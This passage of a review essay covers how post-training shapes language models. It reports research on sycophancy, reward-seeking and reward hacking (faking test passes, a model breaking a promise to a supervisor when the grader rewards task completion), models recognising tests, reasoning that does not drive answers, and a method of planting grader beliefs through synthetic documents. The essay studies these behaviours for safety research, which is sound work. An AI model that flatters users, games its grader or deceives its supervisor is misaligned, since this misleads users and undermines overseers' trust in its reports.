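|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Agreeing with opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
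| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Flattering advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Supervised fine-tuning had much larger effects, in both directions. It made all three models more agreeable about opinions and advice but less likely to drop a correct answer.

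This evidence counts strongly against the claim that preference training alone creates sycophancy, but less strongly against the claim that raters' preferences contribute to it. Developers often take fine-tuning examples from existing models. If those models had gone through preference training, a new model could pick up their raters' tastes by imitating the examples. A behaviour may therefore appear at a different training stage from the one that first produced it.

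Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that sycophancy covers two behaviours. One is deferring to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model they tested already did this, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. The other is giving up a stated answer when the user objects. When the user objected without giving a reason, the base models mostly kept their answers, while the released models abandoned more than half of the answers they had held least firmly. In Tülu 3, this second behaviour peaked after supervised fine-tuning and preference training reduced it, whereas in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage.

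The two studies' results for base models seem to conflict, since the models often gave way to pressure in the first and rarely did in the second. But Yang and colleagues used up to four escalating rebuttals with reasons and citations, while Yao and colleagues used one objection with no argument.

Counting changed answers can also mislead, since a model can look less sycophantic only because it is more confident. Yao and colleagues measure the gap in log-probability between a model's answer and an alternative, and how much a user's claim narrows it. Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a wrong one 20%, a gap of 1.1. If a user's claim shifts the gap by 1.5 toward the wrong answer, the model switches to it. After post-training (all the stages that follow pretraining), the probabilities might be 98% and 1%, a gap of 4.6, and the same shift would leave the answer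 unchanged.

Sycophancy persists in these open models, but the amount depends on how the model was trained. On the pressure test, SmolLM3's score fell at every training stage. After a user named an alternative answer, the released version of Qwen2.5 kept about three quarters of its most firmly held answers, while three other released models changed nearly all of theirs. The models in the stage-by-stage comparisons had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about the largest commercial systems of late 2026.

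### Loss of variety

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta et al., 2023) compared the stages of training. Models trained with RLHF performed better on unfamiliar inputs than those trained with supervised fine-tuning, but their output was less varied.

The objective does not fully explain this loss, because under the penalised optimum, two answers that raters like equally keep the relative probabilities they had before this training. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace the loss to typicality bias, in which raters tend to favour text that feels familiar, and report finding this bias in existing preference data. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters lean towards responses to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct.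 More data from such raters would not remove the bias, because a reward model that predicted their preferences perfectly would reproduce it.

A very slight rater bias toward familiar text can make a model much more likely to write it. Suppose a base model writes one of two equally good story openings twice as often as the other, and raters pick the more familiar one 51.7% of the time. That corresponds to a reward difference of 0.07. With a penalty strength β of 0.05, the optimal model writes the familiar opening eight times as often as the other.

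Imitation can also narrow a model's output. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's stock story about a man named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. It also describes a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and direct preference optimisation (DPO) reduced it. In other model families, though, the largest drop came during supervised fine-tuning. Some models are more varied than the human text they should match.

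*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose evenly among several options, and more than 94% of calls returned the same one. For some prompts, the log-probability gap between options exceeded 14 nats, meaning one option was more than a million times as likely as another. The paper attributes this to training on instructions in general, not to preference training in particular.

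Prompts can recover some of the variety. *Verbalized Sampling* has a model write out a probability distribution over answers instead of giving one, but *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this worked no better than asking for all the answers at once. With either prompt, a model that repeats itself across separate calls can often produce the alternatives. Changes to training can also help. *PRISM* (2026) gives the model a controllable way to sample different kinds of answer, which kept its attempts varied during reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

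### Loss of calibration

GPT-4 was less well calibrated after post-training than before, according to its technical report. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. If a model is 95% confident in 60 of its 100 answers but only 70% of those are right, and 60% confident in the other 40 and 60% of those are right, the error is 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 0, or 15 percentage points.

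This side effect would occur even with perfect raters. Suppose that on a certain kind of question a model can narrow the answer to two options, and the first is right 60% of the time. The next-token prediction loss is lowest when the model gives the first option a probability of 60%. If raters always choose the correct answer, so that a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the first option's average reward is 0.2 higher. At β = 0.05, the best policy chooses it 98.8% of the time. That option is still right only 60% of the time, so the model's probabilities no longer show how uncertain it should be.

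*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested this idea on three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated, while the one that also had DPO was significantly miscalibrated. Unlike the loss used to train the first two, DPO's loss does not reward accurate probabilities.

But the type of loss can't be the whole cause. In the models that Yao and colleagues studied, post-training multiplied the typical lead of the chosen answer by 2 to 20, and in OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 the lead was already growing during supervised fine-tuning. Accuracy mostly changed by only a few points. A loss that rewards accurate probabilities matches a model to its training examples, and if the answers in those examples are all certain, the model can learn to answer with certainty too.

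The chat format may also contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

Miscalibration is common but not inevitable. *SupportCal* (2026) finds that base models often remain better calibrated than their post-trained versions. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), however, finds that Qwen3's post-trained models are better calibrated than its base models at every size tested. Nobody has yet isolated which part of Qwen3's training was responsible.

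An alternative to changing the training is to adjust the model's reported probabilities afterwards, which leaves the model itself unchanged. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used a small base model as a reference to correct GPT-4o's confidence, reducing its calibration error from 21.2% to 7.0%.

### Who the raters were and what they were asked

InstructGPT's contractors judged responses to prompts that other people had written, so they had to guess what the user wanted. They put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned from judgments made under different priorities from those used in the final evaluation.

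The choice of individual contractors seems to have mattered less. Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. A reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters whose data it was trained on and 69.6% of those made by other raters. But all the raters came through the same hiring companies, and two raters from the training group agreed on only about 73% of comparisons.

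Sharma and colleagues came closest to separating the judge's effect from that of optimisation. They collected 266 common misconceptions and had a model, prompted to be sycophantic, write 4,096 replies to each. For each misconception, they kept the reply that a judge scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen replies were sycophantic when Claude 2's reward model was the judge, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always favoured the truth. The replies and the selection method were the same, so the judge accounts for the difference. Across all the misconceptions, the reward model picked truthful replies more often when a request for truthful answers was placed before the conversation.

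Human judges had similar trouble. Crowd-workers usually preferred a reply that corrected a misconception and explained why, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, and they did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves, so some of their errors came from not knowing the answer rather than from enjoying flattery. Experts, or raters with time and reference material, might reward truth more consistently under the same training objective.

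Whether agreement is sycophantic also depends on the kind of question. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that the chosen responses were, on average, somewhat more validating than the rejected ones. The differences were often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. Penalizing all agreement would discourage those answers too, so a developer who wants less sycophancy needs raters or a reward model that can tell whether the user's claim is true.

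## Effects of correctness rewards outside the rewarded tasks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores a model only on tasks whose answers a program can check, but it changes parameters that the model also uses for other tasks. Training on mathematics can therefore affect how well a model writes code, how readily it responds "I don't know", and whose wishes it follows when people want different things.

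### Transfer to other skills

Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics, science questions, coding, planning and everyday instructions. Most of the models that had improved at mathematics improved little elsewhere. Because these models had learned mathematics in different ways, the researchers also trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, once by imitation and once by reinforcement learning. The version trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other subjects, while imitation often made the model lose general abilities.

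Chu and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* when they changed the rules of two tasks between training and testing. In one task, the model navigated streets using compass directions during training and had to use left and right in the test. In the other, it combined the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

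| Accuracy under the new rule | Before further training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |

Supervised fine-tuning was still useful as a first step, because it taught the model an answer format that the program could grade. Both tests are close to the training tasks, so coping with a change such as a new value for jacks doesn't show that a model can do unrelated work such as drafting a contract.

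*RL's Razor* (2025), by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, explains why reinforcement learning does less damage to old skills than supervised fine-tuning. Models forgot more when training moved their answers on the new task further from their original ones, measured by KL divergence. Suppose a model solves a problem with algebra in 9% of attempts and with a diagram in 1%, and fails in the rest. If a reward treats both methods alike and training preserves their ratio, the model learns to solve the problem every time, using algebra in 90% of attempts and diagrams in 10%, which is 2.3 nats from where it started. If it instead learns from a textbook that uses only diagrams, it also solves the problem every time but ends up 4.6 nats away.

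A model trained by imitation can also stay close to the starting model if someone chooses its examples for that purpose. When Shenfeld and colleagues did this in a small experiment, it forgot less than the model trained with reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning's advantage seems to come mainly from its training data, which are the model's own attempts.

### Knowing when not to answer

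Some questions have no good answer because they rest on a false premise, leave out a necessary fact, or concern something nobody knows. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025) collected such questions from 20 datasets and tested 20 models on them. Training for reasoning reduced the models' ability to abstain from answering by an average of 24%. The decline also occurred in mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers train reasoning models most.

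Right-or-wrong grading gives "I don't know" no more credit than an error, so training with it should make models less likely to decline to answer. The choice of problems may matter as much. A typical set of mathematics problems contains only problems with answers, so declining is never correct, and even a grader designed to reward abstention would rarely have reason to.

Imitation training on long worked solutions can have the same effect as the reward, and so can preference training. The loss is not inevitable. As an earlier section described, adding a reward for "I don't know" to RLVR reduced wrong answers. Developers could also include unanswerable problems in training. Either measure alone could teach the model to give up on hard problems, so the training set also needs difficult questions that have answers.

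### Reasoning that may not affect the answer

RLVR usually grades only the final answer, so a model can earn the full reward even if its written reasoning contributes nothing. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested how often this happens. They measured two properties of the reasoning of small Qwen2.5 models before and after training them on 40 kinds of generated puzzle.

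Causal importance measures whether the answer depends on the reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token, force the model to answer, and record the probability it gives to the answer it would otherwise have reached. If p_k is that probability after k tokens and p_T is the probability after all T tokens, then

causal importance = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move further apart. Suppose a model finishes 95% sure of its answer. If it was 90% sure before it wrote anything and stayed at 90% until the end, the score is about 0.005, using natural logarithms. If it was only 10% sure during the first four fifths of the reasoning and 95% sure after that, the score is about 0.34.

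Sufficiency measures whether someone else could follow the reasoning to an answer. The researchers delete any explicit statement of the answer from the reasoning and give the rest to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. If GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times, the reasoning counts as sufficient. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass with some steps missing.

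RLVR improved accuracy, but with the 3-billion-parameter model, the causal importance of the reasoning to the answer fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and the sufficiency of the reasoning for reaching the answer fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Where it was close to zero, the model had in effect settled on an answer before writing its reasoning. On geometry problems, training tended to produce useful intermediate calculations, such as the slopes of lines and the point where they meet. On problems about rearranging a matrix, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

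This is probably because many of the puzzles did not require written reasoning. When Yu and colleagues trained the model to answer directly instead, it improved about as much on the tasks with low scores. Where RLVR raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, both measures reliably rose. The reward therefore seems to make reasoning matter only when the model needs it to succeed.

The problem was fairly easy to correct. A little supervised fine-tuning on good reasoning before RLVR raised both scores. Adding the two measures to the reward also raised them, and accuracy was still as high as with ordinary RLVR. The starting model mattered here too. When its reasoning on a task was already clear and important, the reasoning tended to stay that way.

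On harder tasks, a model's reasoning can become hard for people to read while remaining useful to the model. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) examines how reasoning drifts into odd or apparently meaningless language. A correctness reward scores strange and plain phrases equally if both lead to the right answer, while supervised fine-tuning penalises departures from the example. Koller proves that RLVR therefore places no limit on the drift, whereas supervised fine-tuning does. In experiments, drift appeared specifically when the model had to learn reasoning that researchers could not elicit from the base model.

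Koller also proves that limiting the drift limits the expected reward. This is compatible with the finding that the remedies above did not reduce accuracy, because the two results concern different tasks. Yu and colleagues mostly chose puzzles that the starting model could sometimes solve, whereas Koller is concerned with new kinds of reasoning. Yu and colleagues' sufficiency score also measures only whether another model can reach an answer from the text, which it might do even if the text is quite unusual. It is still uncertain whether developers can keep reasoning readable on the hardest tasks with little loss of performance.

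### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

Training on graded tasks may also teach a model to think about how it is graded. Reward-seeking means acting on what the model believes its grader rewards, rather than on what the task requires or the user wants. People often confuse it with reward hacking, which means earning a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives examples of each occurring without the other.

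| | Unintended behaviour that earns reward | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The model reasons about reward | It writes code that fakes a pass on the tests, having concluded that this will score higher | It leaves the tests alone, having concluded that a grader would catch it |
| The model does not reason about reward | A simulated boat spins in circles because this collects points | It solves the coding task as asked |

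The two models in the right-hand column behave identically, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them. They might behave differently if the grader disappeared or began to reward something else.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them by changing what a model believes about its grader. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. For the study, they defined reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

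The simplest way to test whether a model will favour a grader over the user would be to describe the grader in the prompt, and this sometimes works. When a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones, a late version of OpenAI's o3 answered 4. But models can also recognise such a prompt as a test. In a similar case, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and submitted the code the user wanted, so it is unclear whether it was trying to satisfy the user or whoever it suspected was testing it.

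Reading the model's reasoning is also an unreliable way to detect actions aimed at the grader. In the researchers' tests, two versions of o3 mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took such actions in 39–42%, so they sometimes acted without mentioning a grader.

### Planting beliefs about a grader

Højmark and colleagues therefore put the belief into the model's training data. Their method, contrastive synthetic document fine-tuning, has four steps:

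1. Describe an imaginary world in which the grader and another authority want opposite things. For example, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer step-by-step loops.
2. Have a language model turn each authority's description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers.
3. Train one copy of the model to predict the text of these documents, and train a second copy on a set with the two preferences exchanged.
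4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use comprehensions.

The grader gap is the rate of comprehensions in the copy that believes the grader likes them, minus the rate in the copy that believes the grader dislikes them. If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. The documents describe only what each authority prefers. If they also showed AI models complying, the model might simply copy that behaviour.

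The documents must describe a second authority because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In early trials, the documents described only one authority. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership would endorse the law, and began using comprehensions. When the grader and the user or developer have opposing preferences, that inference can no longer explain the model's behaviour.

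To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each copy was trained to please, but the results were less clear elsewhere. A reader of the forum version, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, pointed out that on three of four broader tests, the model trained to please users showed almost no preference between users and graders, or leaned slightly towards graders. The unmodified model already leaned towards graders, which may have hidden some of the effect.

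### How o3 changed during training

The researchers then applied the method to intermediate versions of o3 from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. Across 14 programming tests, the grader gap tended to grow during training. The gaps between other pairs, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. Those gaps should also have grown if later versions had only absorbed the documents better.

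Coding style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the experiment with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that wanted honesty. The other set swapped what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted.

| How often o3 broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
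|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task did not make it more dishonest. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it much more honest. In the earlier version, both sets of documents reduced broken promises, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. The late version's honesty therefore depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

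Training a model to cheat also increased its grader gap. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, describes tests on two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. In gpt-oss-120b, the gap on comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points. The gap changed much less in a version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned to hack less strongly. The 33-point gap in gpt-oss-120b before this training also shows that unfinished versions of o3 are not the only models that tend to favour the grader.

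The origin of this tendency is less clear. One reader suggests that models learn the ideas of tests, examiners and marks in pretraining, and that reinforcement learning strengthens these ideas whenever they help the model earn reward. Researchers could test this by removing such ideas from the pretraining text, much as Rathi and Radford removed medicine. The same reader quotes an Anthropic document about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in which researchers suppressed the models' internal signals of being graded. This mainly reduced habits of style and presentation that graders had encouraged. It caused no serious increase in misbehaviour, so awareness of a grader may often affect only minor choices.

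### The attempt to repeat the result on Olmo 3

The o3 versions are private, but Olmo 3's developers published versions of their model from before and after RLVR. During a training course, vigji (2026) applied the same method to these versions in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* and did not replicate the effect. This is good evidence that RLVR does not always produce reward-seeking, but weaker evidence against the o3 result, because the models and their training differed in many ways.

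RLVR does seem to affect a related habit in the same family of models, saying that they may be taking a test. In *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, the rate of such statements roughly doubled between two 32-billion-parameter versions that differed only by about three extra weeks of RLVR. The rate was about 1% during pretraining, then rose with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply with preference training and rose again with RLVR.

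A model can evidently become more likely to mention a test without becoming more likely to side with its grader. But one measurement counts remarks in the model's reasoning, while the other compares its behavior under opposite beliefs. A model that rarely mentions tests could still be a reward-seeker.

### Why a trait becomes more common

A trait can spread during training because it earns reward itself or because it happens to accompany something else that does. A developer who knows only that the trait spread can't tell what to change. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem, eight with a sound method that always works and eight with a bad one that always fails. The phrase "let me be careful" appears in six of the good attempts and two of the bad ones. Under GRPO, each success gets an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, so attempts with the phrase average +0.5 and those without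 it average −0.5. Training will make the phrase more common even though it had no effect on the answers. If the trait were dishonesty, it would matter a great deal whether it had earned reward itself or only accompanied something that did.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested it across different reinforcement learning set-ups. They want to measure why misaligned traits spread instead of arguing about it, so that developers can address the cause rather than penalise each bad behaviour as it appears.

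A separate formula in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how two quantities combine. For a behaviour that appears in a share π of attempts, with an average advantage Ā, each batch of GRPO training adds

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

to its log-weight, the internal score that determines how likely it is. The factor κη is a constant for the training recipe. If attempts with the behaviour score g standard deviations above the others, their average advantage is g(1 − π), and the push is proportional to g · π(1 − π). At a share of 1% this is about 0.01g, and at 50% it is 0.25g. A rare behaviour therefore spreads slowly at first even when it pays well, and speeds up as it becomes common.

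The *Beam Model Technical Report* found that reinforcement learning could dramatically change how common a behaviour was, although the model's behaviour after supervised fine-tuning was still informative. A behaviour's starting frequency and advantage together predicted the change better than frequency alone. Other companies had recently reported that most of a model's safety-related behaviour is already in place after supervised fine-tuning.

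Whether reward-seeking spreads may depend on how many kinds of task training includes. For example, a habit of working out what the grader rewards might appear in only 0.1% of attempts but help on every kind of task, while a trick that helps on just one kind might appear in 10% of attempts at it. If both give the same advantage, the general habit receives as much total reinforcement as the trick once training includes about 100 kinds of task. If the habit started at 0.01%, this would take about 1,000 kinds.

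*Physics of RL* finds a similar relation in a mathematical toy model. When training is more varied, reward-seeking can start out rarer and still come to dominate. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when initial frequency and training variety are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Differences in training variety may partly explain the different results on o3 and Olmo 3, but testing this would require training runs that differ only in task variety.

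### Rubrics and beneficial traits

When no program can mark the work, developers can use a rubric instead of preference training. A rubric lists what a good response to a particular prompt should do or avoid. Developers reward the model for meeting these criteria, so the reward is only as good as the criteria and the person or system that applies them.

At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues used rubrics to train models for good conduct, as described in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They had a language model write difficult conversations about 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields such as medicine, law and engineering. In one conversation, a warehouse director wants the lights on 620 robots to look brighter before an important visit in 50 minutes. Most of the robots are busy, and the change requires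 new firmware. The rubric favours responses that propose the least risky plan, such as updating only a few robots at their chargers, set clear conditions for stopping, and plainly state the remaining risk.

These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and ordinary training data made up the rest. A comparison model was trained on only ordinary data with the same amount of computing power. On new conversations about the trained traits, the new model scored 0.607 and the comparison model scored 0.406. Across 53 evaluations that other people or teams had designed separately, the new model did better on 44, and the average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant, and the new model did significantly worse on three evaluations.

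The model also improved in subjects that the added conversations did not cover. When those conversations were limited to health, it improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of cheating in code and deception in its reasoning. When health and science conversations were left out, it still improved across a set of ten health and mental-health evaluations. The gains that Jagadeesh and colleagues report from training on beneficial traits include two measures of help with mental health, which rose from 0.385 to 0.479 and from 0.463 to 0.519.

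The researchers suspect that training strengthened general tendencies that affect many kinds of behaviour. Their survey of OpenAI models gives this idea only modest support. Scores on different alignment evaluations were weakly correlated, averaging about 0.11, though this was more than chance would produce. Models that were more open about their reasoning and uncertainty also did better on an internal test of factual accuracy, with a much stronger correlation of 0.93. Rewarding that openness might therefore also reduce invented facts, but a correlation across finished models can't establish this.

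Some of the gains may come from reward-seeking. A model that had become better at recognising what an alignment test rewards would also score higher, and Højmark and colleagues warn that good scores cannot rule this out. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that the model resisted prompts that pushed it towards harmful behaviour, and that it kept more of its good conduct after further training on inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. These results make a superficial change less likely, but the team says further work must establish where the resistance comes from. Measuring the model's grader gap before and after the training would be a more direct check for reward-seeking.

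OpenAI's training conversations are private, so for *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) wrote their own and trained open models. They reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B with 100 steps of GRPO, or about 51,000 attempts. The model behaved better in fields outside the training data and on alignment tests, and it better resisted prompts that gave it a harmful persona. The method worked much less well on two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their conversations may have been too poor to teach these models much, or that newer models had less room to improve. Training the same models on better conversations would help show which explanation is right.

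## What the records of released models show

Controlled experiments mostly use small models, so evidence about the largest systems comes from scores that developers and outside testers publish. If right-or-wrong rewards shape these systems, they should improve fastest on checkable tasks. The scores leave little doubt that models are better at checkable tasks than at comparable work that is hard to check, but they are much weaker evidence that models are also improving faster at checkable tasks.

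### Progress on checkable tasks

In autumn 2026, AI systems solved several of the best-known open problems in mathematics and computer science. In October, for example, OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best answer to many optimisation problems. The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the ones before it.

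Developers can use a check like this as a reward in training, and the finished system can use it while it works. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, AIs can often complete easily checked tasks that would take the best human experts many months, but they need a lot of computing power and have to keep checking whether they have succeeded. Suppose a model finds a valid proof in 1% of its attempts. With a checker and 500 attempts, it has a 99% chance of producing at least one proof that the checker confirms. Without a checker, it would have no reliable way to pick out the five or so valid proofs from the 500 attempts. A famous proof therefore doesn't show how much of the success came from reward training.

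METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, tracks AI progress on software tasks with a measure called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, testers estimate the human time for each task, then fit a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success. In a simple version of the curve, the odds of success are h/t, where h is the horizon and t is the task length. A model with a 16-hour horizon would then succeed on 50% of 16-hour tasks, 80% of four-hour tasks and 33% of 32-hour tasks.

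The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, tested whether progress had sped up. Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of ability and compared how well each curve predicted later scores. Progress had accelerated on three: METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests and Epoch AI's general index. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the progress best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

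All three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where developers can easily use rewards. In the same few months that their use of reinforcement learning changed, developers also gave models more computing power per answer and had them write out their reasoning, so the timing isn't enough to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

Progress on the fourth measure, WeirdML, did not accelerate. In WeirdML, models write programs that classify data, and they get only five attempts and no outside tools. A program scores the results, so checkable answers were evidently not enough to speed up progress. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted conditions. If so, progress speeds up on the tasks developers actually reward, which are only some of the tasks they could reward. However, WeirdML has only about a year of scores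 from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a change.

### Work that is harder to check

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's latest tests also include tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

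A single model can show the same contrast. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 very hard software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. On a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. By November, METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, but limited that judgment to "verifiable tasks". METR thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

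Developers also see uneven AI performance in their own work, as the title of OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) indicates. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). That failure rate doesn't fit well with the simple theory that models do best on tasks whose results can be checked, because engineers can test such code. The coding tasks may have been harder, but in that case difficulty mattered more than whether a program could check the result.

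In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam says he thinks benchmarks give a misleading picture of ordinary work, and points out that tests a machine can score tend to contain clear-cut tasks. Naam compared the task lengths that benchmark trends suggest models can complete 80% of the time with the lengths that OpenAI and Google measured internally. The benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

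Part of this gap could come from tasks that nobody could complete, as Naam's critics have argued. Suppose 15% of a company's tasks are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, a model has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. On the simple curve above, this cuts the 80% horizon to about a quarter of its length, even though the model is no worse at any task. Naam's benchmark figures are also estimates, converted from Epoch AI's general index into task lengths, so conversion errors affect the ratios.

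Still, there are good reasons to expect some gap. METR (2026) notes that the tasks are self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months require collaboration. None of the tasks involves back-and-forth with a person. A model with a three-year horizon might therefore be unable to take over a three-year project.

### A delay or a slower rise?

In June 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord disputed Anthropic's claim that models improve uniformly. Ord expects hard-to-check skills to follow a lower curve than checkable ones. Benjamin Todd, who writes about the future of AI, is more optimistic about hard-to-check skills. In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026), Todd argues that people confuse being worse at something with not improving quickly at it. Todd thinks the hard-to-check skills are a couple of years behind and catching up to where the checkable ones are now.

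A large gap on a given day could result from either a fixed delay or slower growth. Suppose horizons on checkable tasks double every 3.6 months, and horizons on other tasks follow the same curve two years later. Two years contain 6.7 doublings, so the second set will always be about 100 times shorter, even though it grows just as fast. If the second set instead doubles only every 7.2 months, the ratio between them also doubles every 7.2 months, and the delay keeps getting longer.

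By this arithmetic, Naam's ratios of 33 and 41 correspond to delays of about 18 and 19 months. These are close to what Todd would expect, though Naam presents the ratios as a reason to doubt forecasts of rapid progress. A bigger challenge to Todd is Naam's evidence that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends implied. But that evidence covers only four months at one company, and employees may hand over harder work as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

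There is also a good theoretical case for a slower rise. RLVR needs many reliably graded attempts. If a developer has to wait weeks to learn whether a research direction was worthwhile, the model gets far fewer graded attempts to train on for the same time and money. Gains from checkable tasks may carry over only in part, and Epoch AI found its acceleration in the subjects that are easiest to grade.

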